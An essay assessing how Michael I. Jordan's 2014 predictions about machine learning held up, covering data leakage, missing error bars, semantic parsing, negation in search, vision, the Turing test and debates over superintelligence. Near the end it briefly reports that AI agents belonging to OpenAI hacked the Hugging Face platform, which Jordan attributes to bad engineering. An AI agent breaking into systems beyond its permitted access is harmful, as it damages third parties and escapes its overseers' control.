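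The healthy birth proves little, since a 1 in 20 risk still leaves a 95% chance of a healthy birth. The rise in diagnoses is better evidence, although it is only a recollection. Jordan described to Gomes the problem of testing too many hypotheses, but this story illustrates a different one. Even without that mistake, the British researchers' finding could have been sound for their machine and misleading for another.

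In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) treat this kind of mismatch as one form of leakage, a family of errors that make a model look better in testing than it is. In other forms, information from the test data slips into training, or the model uses a feature that gives the answer away. They found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers. These totals don't give an error rate, because the list collects reviews that found problems, and part of the growth must come from more people looking. But some of the reviews are alarming, including one that found faults in 156 of 171 papers on law.

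Kapoor and Narayanan also examined studies that predicted civil wars and had reported that complex models clearly beat logistic regression. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models did not do substantially better. The errors were in the data and code, so nobody could have caught them by reading the papers.

The closest match to Jordan's original argument comes from psychiatry. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, screened 95 articles on detecting schizophrenia from EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. About 65% of them made errors that let information leak. The median accuracy was 97% with leakage and 86% without it. Some researchers had used the whole dataset to choose the most predictive features before splitting it into training and test data. Jordan had warned against using the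 same data to suggest a hypothesis and to confirm it, as these researchers did.

Racz and Csukly measured the effect on three public datasets, each with 28 to 84 people and hundreds of features per person. When they kept only the ten best features, choosing them before the split raised accuracy by 8.7 points on average. In other tests, which kept half the features, it made almost no difference. That makes sense, because stricter selection gives more of an advantage to features that look useful by chance. A cruder mistake, putting segments of the same person's recording in both the training and the test data, did more harm because the model could recognise the person instead of the illness. Keeping each person's segments together lowered accuracy in the smallest dataset from 97% to 65%.

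The same thing happens with brain scans. A review of 44 studies, *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, describes an experiment in which accuracy was 94% when slices of one person's scan could appear in both the training and test data, and 66% when they could not. Only two of the 44 studies met all three of the review's standards. Another review, *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, was more encouraging, rating 85 of 91 studies as having a low risk of leakage. But it relied on what the researchers reported, and the civil war studies are a good reason to be cautious about such reports.

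Jordan's warning was therefore sound, although "big data" is an odd name for the problem here, because the EEG datasets were tiny. They had few people and many features, and his counting argument applies most strongly to data like that.

### Are the error bars still missing?

Jordan told Gomes that error bars were missing from much of the machine-learning literature. A decade later, they were still mostly missing from work on language models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that this does not make every difference between models noise. Whether a difference is noise depends on the size of the test. A score of 80% on 100 questions has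 a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, while on 10,000 questions the margin is under 1 point.

Benchmarks for writing code have a related weakness. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a careful tester runs them more than once. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) reviewed 672 benchmarks and found no repeated experiments in at least 205.

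In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) collected results from 885 papers on models for networks such as molecules or citations, and tested the differences between the results where the papers reported enough detail. Ritzert found that 67% of papers included at least one result for an older method that was significantly worse than a result already published for the same method. Jordan's objection applies to this figure, because Ritzert did not correct for multiple comparisons. Even if nothing were wrong, a paper with 20 independent comparisons would have about a 40% chance of at least one such result. But many of the gaps were large, so chance is unlikely to explain them all.

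Jordan has worked on the problem himself. He is one of the five authors of Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, which shows how to put valid error bars on an average when most of the data are a model's predictions. Suppose that an automatic grader marks 20,000 of a chatbot's answers and passes 80% of them. Human experts mark another 200 answers, which the grader also marks. It wrongly passes 14 of those and wrongly fails 4, so it is too generous by 10 in 200, or 5 points. The corrected estimate is 80 − 5 = 75%. The 95% margin is

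1.96 × √(σ²₁/n + σ²₂/N),

where σ²₁ is the variance of the grader's errors, σ²₂ is the variance of its marks, n is 200 and N is 20,000. This gives about 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 from the human marks alone. The experts would have had to mark about 420 answers to do as well without the grader. The method works however bad the grader is, though a bad one won't narrow the margin. In its basic form, it does require that both sets of answers come from the same population and that nobody trained the grader on the 200 expert marks.

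Angelopoulos and colleagues note that their formula for an average was already known in survey sampling. They extended the approach to many other quantities and to any machine-learning model. The paper appeared in *Science*, according to the references in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that applies the method to testing AI. The method delivers part of what Jordan asked for in 2014, since it puts error bars around averages, but he wanted them around "all our predictions". He also said the work would take decades, which looks about right so far.

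### The winter that didn't come

Gomes asked Jordan what might happen to the field "if we remain on the trajectory you're describing". Jordan predicted a "big-data winter". Within two to five years, he said, people would say that big data had come and gone, and that "It was wrong." After that, it would be "very hard to get resources to do data analysis". He gave the interview in October 2014, so he was predicting a backlash between October 2016 and October 2019.

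Jordan was about half right that people would declare big data dead. The phrase did go out of fashion. Gartner, the research firm that had defined it, dropped big data from its annual chart of emerging technologies in 2015, a year before Jordan's window opened. Some companies that sold big-data software got into trouble. MapR, one of the best known, nearly closed in 2019 and sold its assets to Hewlett Packard Enterprise. But Jordan expected people to conclude that the idea had been a mistake, and few did. Gartner said it dropped big data because it had become too widespread to count as emerging. Much of the excitement moved to related work under other names. In August 2018, in the middle of Jordan's window, Wladawsky-Berger (2018) noted that Gartner had put machine learning and deep learning at the top of its "hype cycle", the point of greatest excitement.

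The prediction about resources was wrong. In 2016 the US National Science Foundation named "Harnessing the Data Revolution" as one of its ten big ideas for future investment. Stanford's AI Index put worldwide funding for AI start-ups at $40.4 billion in 2018, up from $1.3 billion in 2010. Databricks, a data-analysis company founded by researchers from AMPLab, raised $400 million in October 2019, the month the five years ended. These figures don't show how easily individual statisticians got grants, and the AI Index total includes much besides data analysis, but they show funding growing rather than a winter. Jordan was still complaining about too much enthusiasm by then. Wladawsky-Berger quotes him as writing that AI had become "the mantra of our current era".

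Jordan's forecast was wrong, and the condition in Gomes's question, that the field stayed on the same path, doesn't excuse it. His answer included the words "I am predicting that", with no condition attached, and the field changed rather little in the respects that worried him. Researchers were still publishing benchmarks without error bars in 2024. He wrongly assumed that investors and the public would lose patience with a field that couldn't offer guarantees, when they were mostly content with products that worked often enough to be useful.

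## How did his expectations for vision and language turn out?

Language was the subject Jordan most wanted to work on in 2014, and most of the AI products that later won over the public were chatbots. In the AMA, he said he would spend a hypothetical billion dollars on "a NASA-size program" in natural language processing (NLP), covering everything from the literal meaning of sentences to what people mean by them in context. Manning quoted this answer in *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* in 2015 and disagreed with part of it.

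### Two doubts about deep learning

Jordan doubted that deep learning would solve NLP, partly because its results were weaker in language than in vision. He was also unconvinced that the way forward in language was to "couple huge amounts of data with black-box learning architectures", meaning general models that learn from data without a hand-built account of how language works.

Jordan had described the state of the field in 2014 accurately, and Manning agreed with him about the results. Deep learning had suddenly cut errors in speech and object recognition by a quarter or a half, but its gains in language were more modest. Most of the language gains came from representing each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar words, and not from deep networks as such. Manning thought dramatic gains might only be possible with signals such as sound and images.

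Manning was "much less convinced" by Jordan's doubt about the method, but he didn't foresee what was coming either. He told his fellow linguists not to panic, because language's particular problems would remain and people who understood language would still design the systems.

Hinton was bolder in his own AMA that November, saying he would be disappointed if, within five years, no system could watch a YouTube video and "tell a story about what happened". He was right that deep learning would make this possible, but too optimistic about the date. By late 2019 systems could caption short clips, but general models took several more years to give a good account of a long video.

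### Turning a question into a query

Jordan told Gomes that he would start with a narrow domain, and that he had already worked on answering questions about geography. *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics* (Liang, Jordan and Klein, 2011) describes the system, which translates a question into a logical form, a precise description of the answer, and runs that against a database.

Jordan's example for Gomes was "What's the second-biggest city in California that is not near a river?" In simplified notation, a logical form for it needs two sets:

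A = {c : c is a city in California}

B = {c : c is near some river}

The answer is the second most populous member of A that is not in B. California's largest cities, in order, are Los Angeles, San Diego, San Jose, San Francisco, Fresno, Sacramento, Long Beach and Oakland. All of them have rivers except San Francisco and Oakland, so the answer is Oakland. A system that ignored the word "not" would return San Diego. The answer also depends on what "near" means. Fresno's northern edge lies along the San Joaquin River, and if the people who built the database didn't count that as near, the answer would be Fresno.

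The difficult step is getting from the sentence to the logical form. Liang and colleagues listed some trigger words by hand, so that "no", "not", "outside" and "exclude" all signal negation. Most nouns could refer to any of several things in the database, and the system had to learn which. For a question x, it builds many candidate logical forms z and gives each a probability proportional to

exp(θ · φ(x, z)).

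Here φ counts features of the match between question and candidate, such as the word "city" going with the database's list of cities, and θ holds a learned weight for each feature. Nobody showed the system a correct logical form. It had only questions and answers, so training raised the total probability of all the candidates that gave the right answer y:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over every z that evaluates to y.

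At first the system could find such a candidate for only about 30% of the training questions. Training on those questions improved the weights, which improved the search, and after a few rounds the system could find one for about 97%.

On a standard collection of 880 questions about US geography, the system got 91.4% of the test answers right. The best earlier system, which had learned from logical forms that people had written, got 88.9%. This was good work, but the domain was tiny, with only 280 different words across the 880 questions. The system also wrongly learned that "sparse" refers to elevation, because Alaska is both the most sparsely populated state and the one with the highest mountain. Jordan had warned Gomes about this kind of spurious pattern. The hand-written list of general trigger words has no entry for "second", so the system probably couldn't have answered his California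 question.

### What a language model does instead

A large language model starts with no database, no list of trigger words and no logical forms. Its developers take an enormous amount of text and adjust the network's weights, by backpropagation, to reduce

−Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the next word or word fragment and the earlier ones are its context. They then train it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers. When someone asks about California, the model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Whatever it has learned about "not", "second" and Oakland is somewhere in the weights.

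This is very nearly the method Jordan doubted. *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (Jordan, 2025) describes it in similar terms, as gradient-based training of large predictive systems in which the main novelty was human language "in truly massive quantities". His doubt was plainly out of date by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but he had only said that he was unconvinced, and in 2014 there was little evidence to convince him.

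He was more definite with Gomes about how progress would happen, and that prediction has held up less well. He said vision had started with faces and speech with single words, and "It's always that kind of progression", from narrow to less narrow. Language models went more or less the other way, with the same model able to answer questions about geography, law and cookery before companies specialised it. Jordan also thought that progress in question answering would depend partly on labels and on paying people to write down what they knew. But people had already written down a huge amount on the internet, and companies mostly used it without paying them, which is now one of his main complaints.

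Logical forms are still useful. A modern assistant can answer a question about a company's sales by writing a database query and running it, much as the geography system did, except that a black-box model now writes the query.

Jordan no longer argues for the older approach. In May 2026, in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial*, he mentioned people who want to put logic and symbols back into AI, and said his intuition about that was no better than anyone else's. Asked about the warnings of Hinton and others, he said that gradient descent at massive scale works "more than we would've ever imagined". He didn't connect this remark with his 2014 doubt, but it seems to be the closest he has come to withdrawing it.

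### The word "not"

Jordan told Gomes that Google was poor at queries containing "not", and many search systems still are. A typical neural search system turns the query and each document into a vector, a long list of numbers, and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. "Cities near a river" and "cities not near a river" share most of their words, so their vectors tend to be close. Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, state that such models "underperform on queries containing negation". A common test, NevIR, uses two documents that differ by a negation and two queries, one for each document. According to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), a system scores only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so guessing earns 25%.

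*Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) tested three search systems on six collections of documents. The study added edited documents that negated some of the original facts, then measured what share of the relevant facts, including the negated ones, appeared in the top 20 results. That share fell for every system on every collection, by between 5 and 27 percentage points. Part of the drop is unsurprising because the 20 results had more facts to cover. But BM25, a decades-old method that mostly counts matching words, had the smallest drop, or tied for it, on five of the six collections. The two neural systems may have started with higher shares, but their better handling of meaning evidently didn't prevent the drop.

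*E-SENS* (2026) offers a remedy that resembles the geography system. It splits a query into what the user wants and what the user wants to exclude, then lowers the score of documents that match the second part, rather than removing them entirely as one would remove set B from set A.

Language models can also mishandle negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that their accuracy changed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or as the word "not". It also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the question contained a simple negation.

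The best models can do better than these failures suggest. Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* recounts that in November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Mathematical proofs are full of negations, and a model that kept losing track of them would have been little help. A leading chatbot should have no trouble with the "not" in Jordan's question, even if its search system still returns some pages about cities on rivers.

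### "What if I sit down on that?"

Jordan told Gomes that people could do several things with a scene that the machines of 2014 could not. People can cope with clutter and huge numbers of categories, and they can see how objects relate to each other. They can also ask "What if I sit down on that?" or wonder what would happen if they put one thing on top of another.

He thought face recognition was largely an engineering problem and would keep improving, and it did. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best software failed to find the right person in a large photo database 4% of the time in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018.

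Cluttered scenes and large numbers of categories are no longer far beyond machines. In November 2025 Meta released SAM 3, a model that finds and outlines every object in a picture matching a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". Meta tested it on about 270,000 concepts and put its performance at 75–80% of a person's.

Models took longer to handle relations between objects. In Winoground, a 2022 test, models had to match two pictures to two captions that used the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". People found this easy, but the models of the time rarely did much better than chance. General models that accept images have since become much better at it and can usually describe how the things in an ordinary photograph are arranged.

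Models have struggled longest with "what if" questions, the weakness Jordan illustrated with his chair example. CausalVQA, which Meta released in June 2025, tests models on questions about short videos of everyday activity. The leading models scored well below people, particularly when they had to say what would happen next or what would happen if something changed. Models have improved since then, so the measured gap is out of date, but LeCun was still making a similar point in late November 2026, when, according to Zoom Tech, he said that current systems could not do some physical, practical tasks that a child learns naturally. LeCun has a reason to stress this weakness, because he favours a rival approach, "world models" that learn to predict the consequences of actions.

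Jordan's list was therefore a good guide to which problems would be hard and, roughly, to the order in which researchers would make progress on them. He was less perceptive when he told Gomes that talk of a revolution was "overwrought", since deep learning went on to bring large advances on nearly everything he listed.

### A media event

Gomes asked Jordan whether a machine would pass the Turing test in his lifetime. Without saying yes or no, Jordan replied that he expected "a slow accumulation of capabilities" in speech, vision and language, with no single moment when people would announce a new intelligent entity. He compared the test to Groundhog Day, calling it "a media event, but something that's not really important".

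In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported that a machine had passed the Turing test. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. If the two were indistinguishable, judges would pick the machine half the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a young, introverted person who knew internet slang, and 36% of the time when it wasn't given that persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

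The result made headlines, and critics objected that five minutes was short and that the judges were not experts. The first complaint is a little unfair, because Alan Turing wrote about five minutes of questioning when he proposed the test in 1950. The effect of the persona is a better reason for caution. The same model passed or failed depending on how it was told to behave, so the test measured its ability to act like a particular kind of person at least as much as its intelligence. Jones treated the result as one piece of evidence about intelligence among many. Jordan's prediction was very good here. On Machine Learning Street Talk, he said that people have solved the old problem of AI "in some ways", if they define it as narrowly as the Turing test does.

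Jordan's expectation of a "slow accumulation" was half right. Progress wasn't slow, but it did come through a series of models, and no date marks the arrival of machine intelligence, although the release of ChatGPT felt like such a date to many people. Jordan had also told Gomes that at some point people would be surprised to find themselves having "a natural conversation with your environment", and eight years later many people were.

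He still resists the idea of a new entity. In Thriving on Overload's *Michael I. Jordan on a collectivist perspective on AI* (2025), he says that someone who uses a language model is dealing with "a collective, not a singular intelligence", because its input came from billions of people. That is a fair description of where the model's knowledge came from, but we can't infer much from it about what the model can do with that knowledge.

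### The singularity in 2014 and 2026

In 2014 Gomes asked Jordan what he would think of someone in Silicon Valley who believed in the singularity. "I luckily never run into such people," he said. He found the subject entertaining, like science fiction, but did not consider it an academic discipline, and he had never seen its enthusiasts produce an idea for an algorithm.

Jordan now works in Paris at Inria, a French research institute. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that he left Silicon Valley partly because he was tired of how people there talked. His view of AI hype has barely changed. When Cerf (2026) asked him about superintelligence in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an October interview for the newspaper *Libération*, he replied that the concept was not absurd but was "a science-fiction term". Cerf traces Jordan's warnings about AI hype to 2019, but Jordan had made similar complaints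 to Gomes in 2014.

Hinton is now Jordan's most prominent opponent. According to Jordan, Hinton believes that researchers have worked out how the brain learns, that they can reproduce it in silicon and copy it at will, and that combining what the copies learn will lead to exponential growth and superintelligence. "None of the steps in this argument is credible," Jordan told Cerf.

Hinton's case is stronger than that. When he left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, he said he had come to suspect that digital networks learn better than brains do. Thousands of identical copies of a network can each train on different data and average the changes to their weights, so every copy learns from all of the data, while people have to pass on what they know a sentence at a time. This argument doesn't need a theory of the brain, and companies already train large models in roughly this way,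 so at least one of the steps that Jordan rejects is routine engineering. Jordan also can't say that Hinton never produced an algorithm, as he said of the enthusiasts in 2014.

Sharing weights makes learning faster, but runaway growth would also require AI to speed up the research that produces better AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, thinks this could happen soon. Zoom Tech reports that after the Riemann proof he predicted that AI might automate much of scientific research, including AI research. Elon Musk went further and posted that the singularity had begun. A mathematical proof doesn't establish either claim, because a computer can check a proof in a way that it can't check most scientific ideas.

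In May, Jordan told Machine Learning Street Talk that foundation models (large general-purpose models) would be at their worst on questions at "the edge of knowledge", where scientists most want answers. He was talking about AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and about unusual proteins that its training data hardly covered. He may well be right about predictions of that kind. But now that the Lean community has certified the proof Alpöge found with Claude, it counts against his claim in mathematics, because it settled a question that had been open since 1859. Jordan had allowed in the same conversation that AI would make mathematicians faster, though he said it wouldn't put them out of business.

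He gave little argument against self-improving AI beyond saying that he didn't see it "getting out of control, like a virus". He said the idea that engineers could fuse many artificial brains into something vastly more powerful was not worth thinking about, whether "it's even true or not". He was more concerned about the effect on people in their twenties, who hear from famous scientists that AI will either solve everything or kill everyone. He called this "so demoralizing". That may be a good reason for scientists to choose their words carefully, but it has no bearing on whether Hinton is right.

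Jordan's own proposals are about economics and statistics. He wants markets in which the people who supply data share in its value. In November 2026 he told Schrepel, in *Michael I. Jordan on AI’s Knowledge Problem*, that language models have no error bars and sound equally certain whatever they are told. He was extending his 2014 complaint to a technology he hadn't expected to work so well.

He was also more persuasive with Cerf when they discussed an actual accident. During the summer, AI agents belonging to OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Jordan dismissed the idea that the agents were self-aware and plotting against humanity, and blamed "bad engineering practices". He said chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how bad they could get. He had made a similar argument to Gomes about bridges, and someone who shares Hinton's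 fears could accept all of it.
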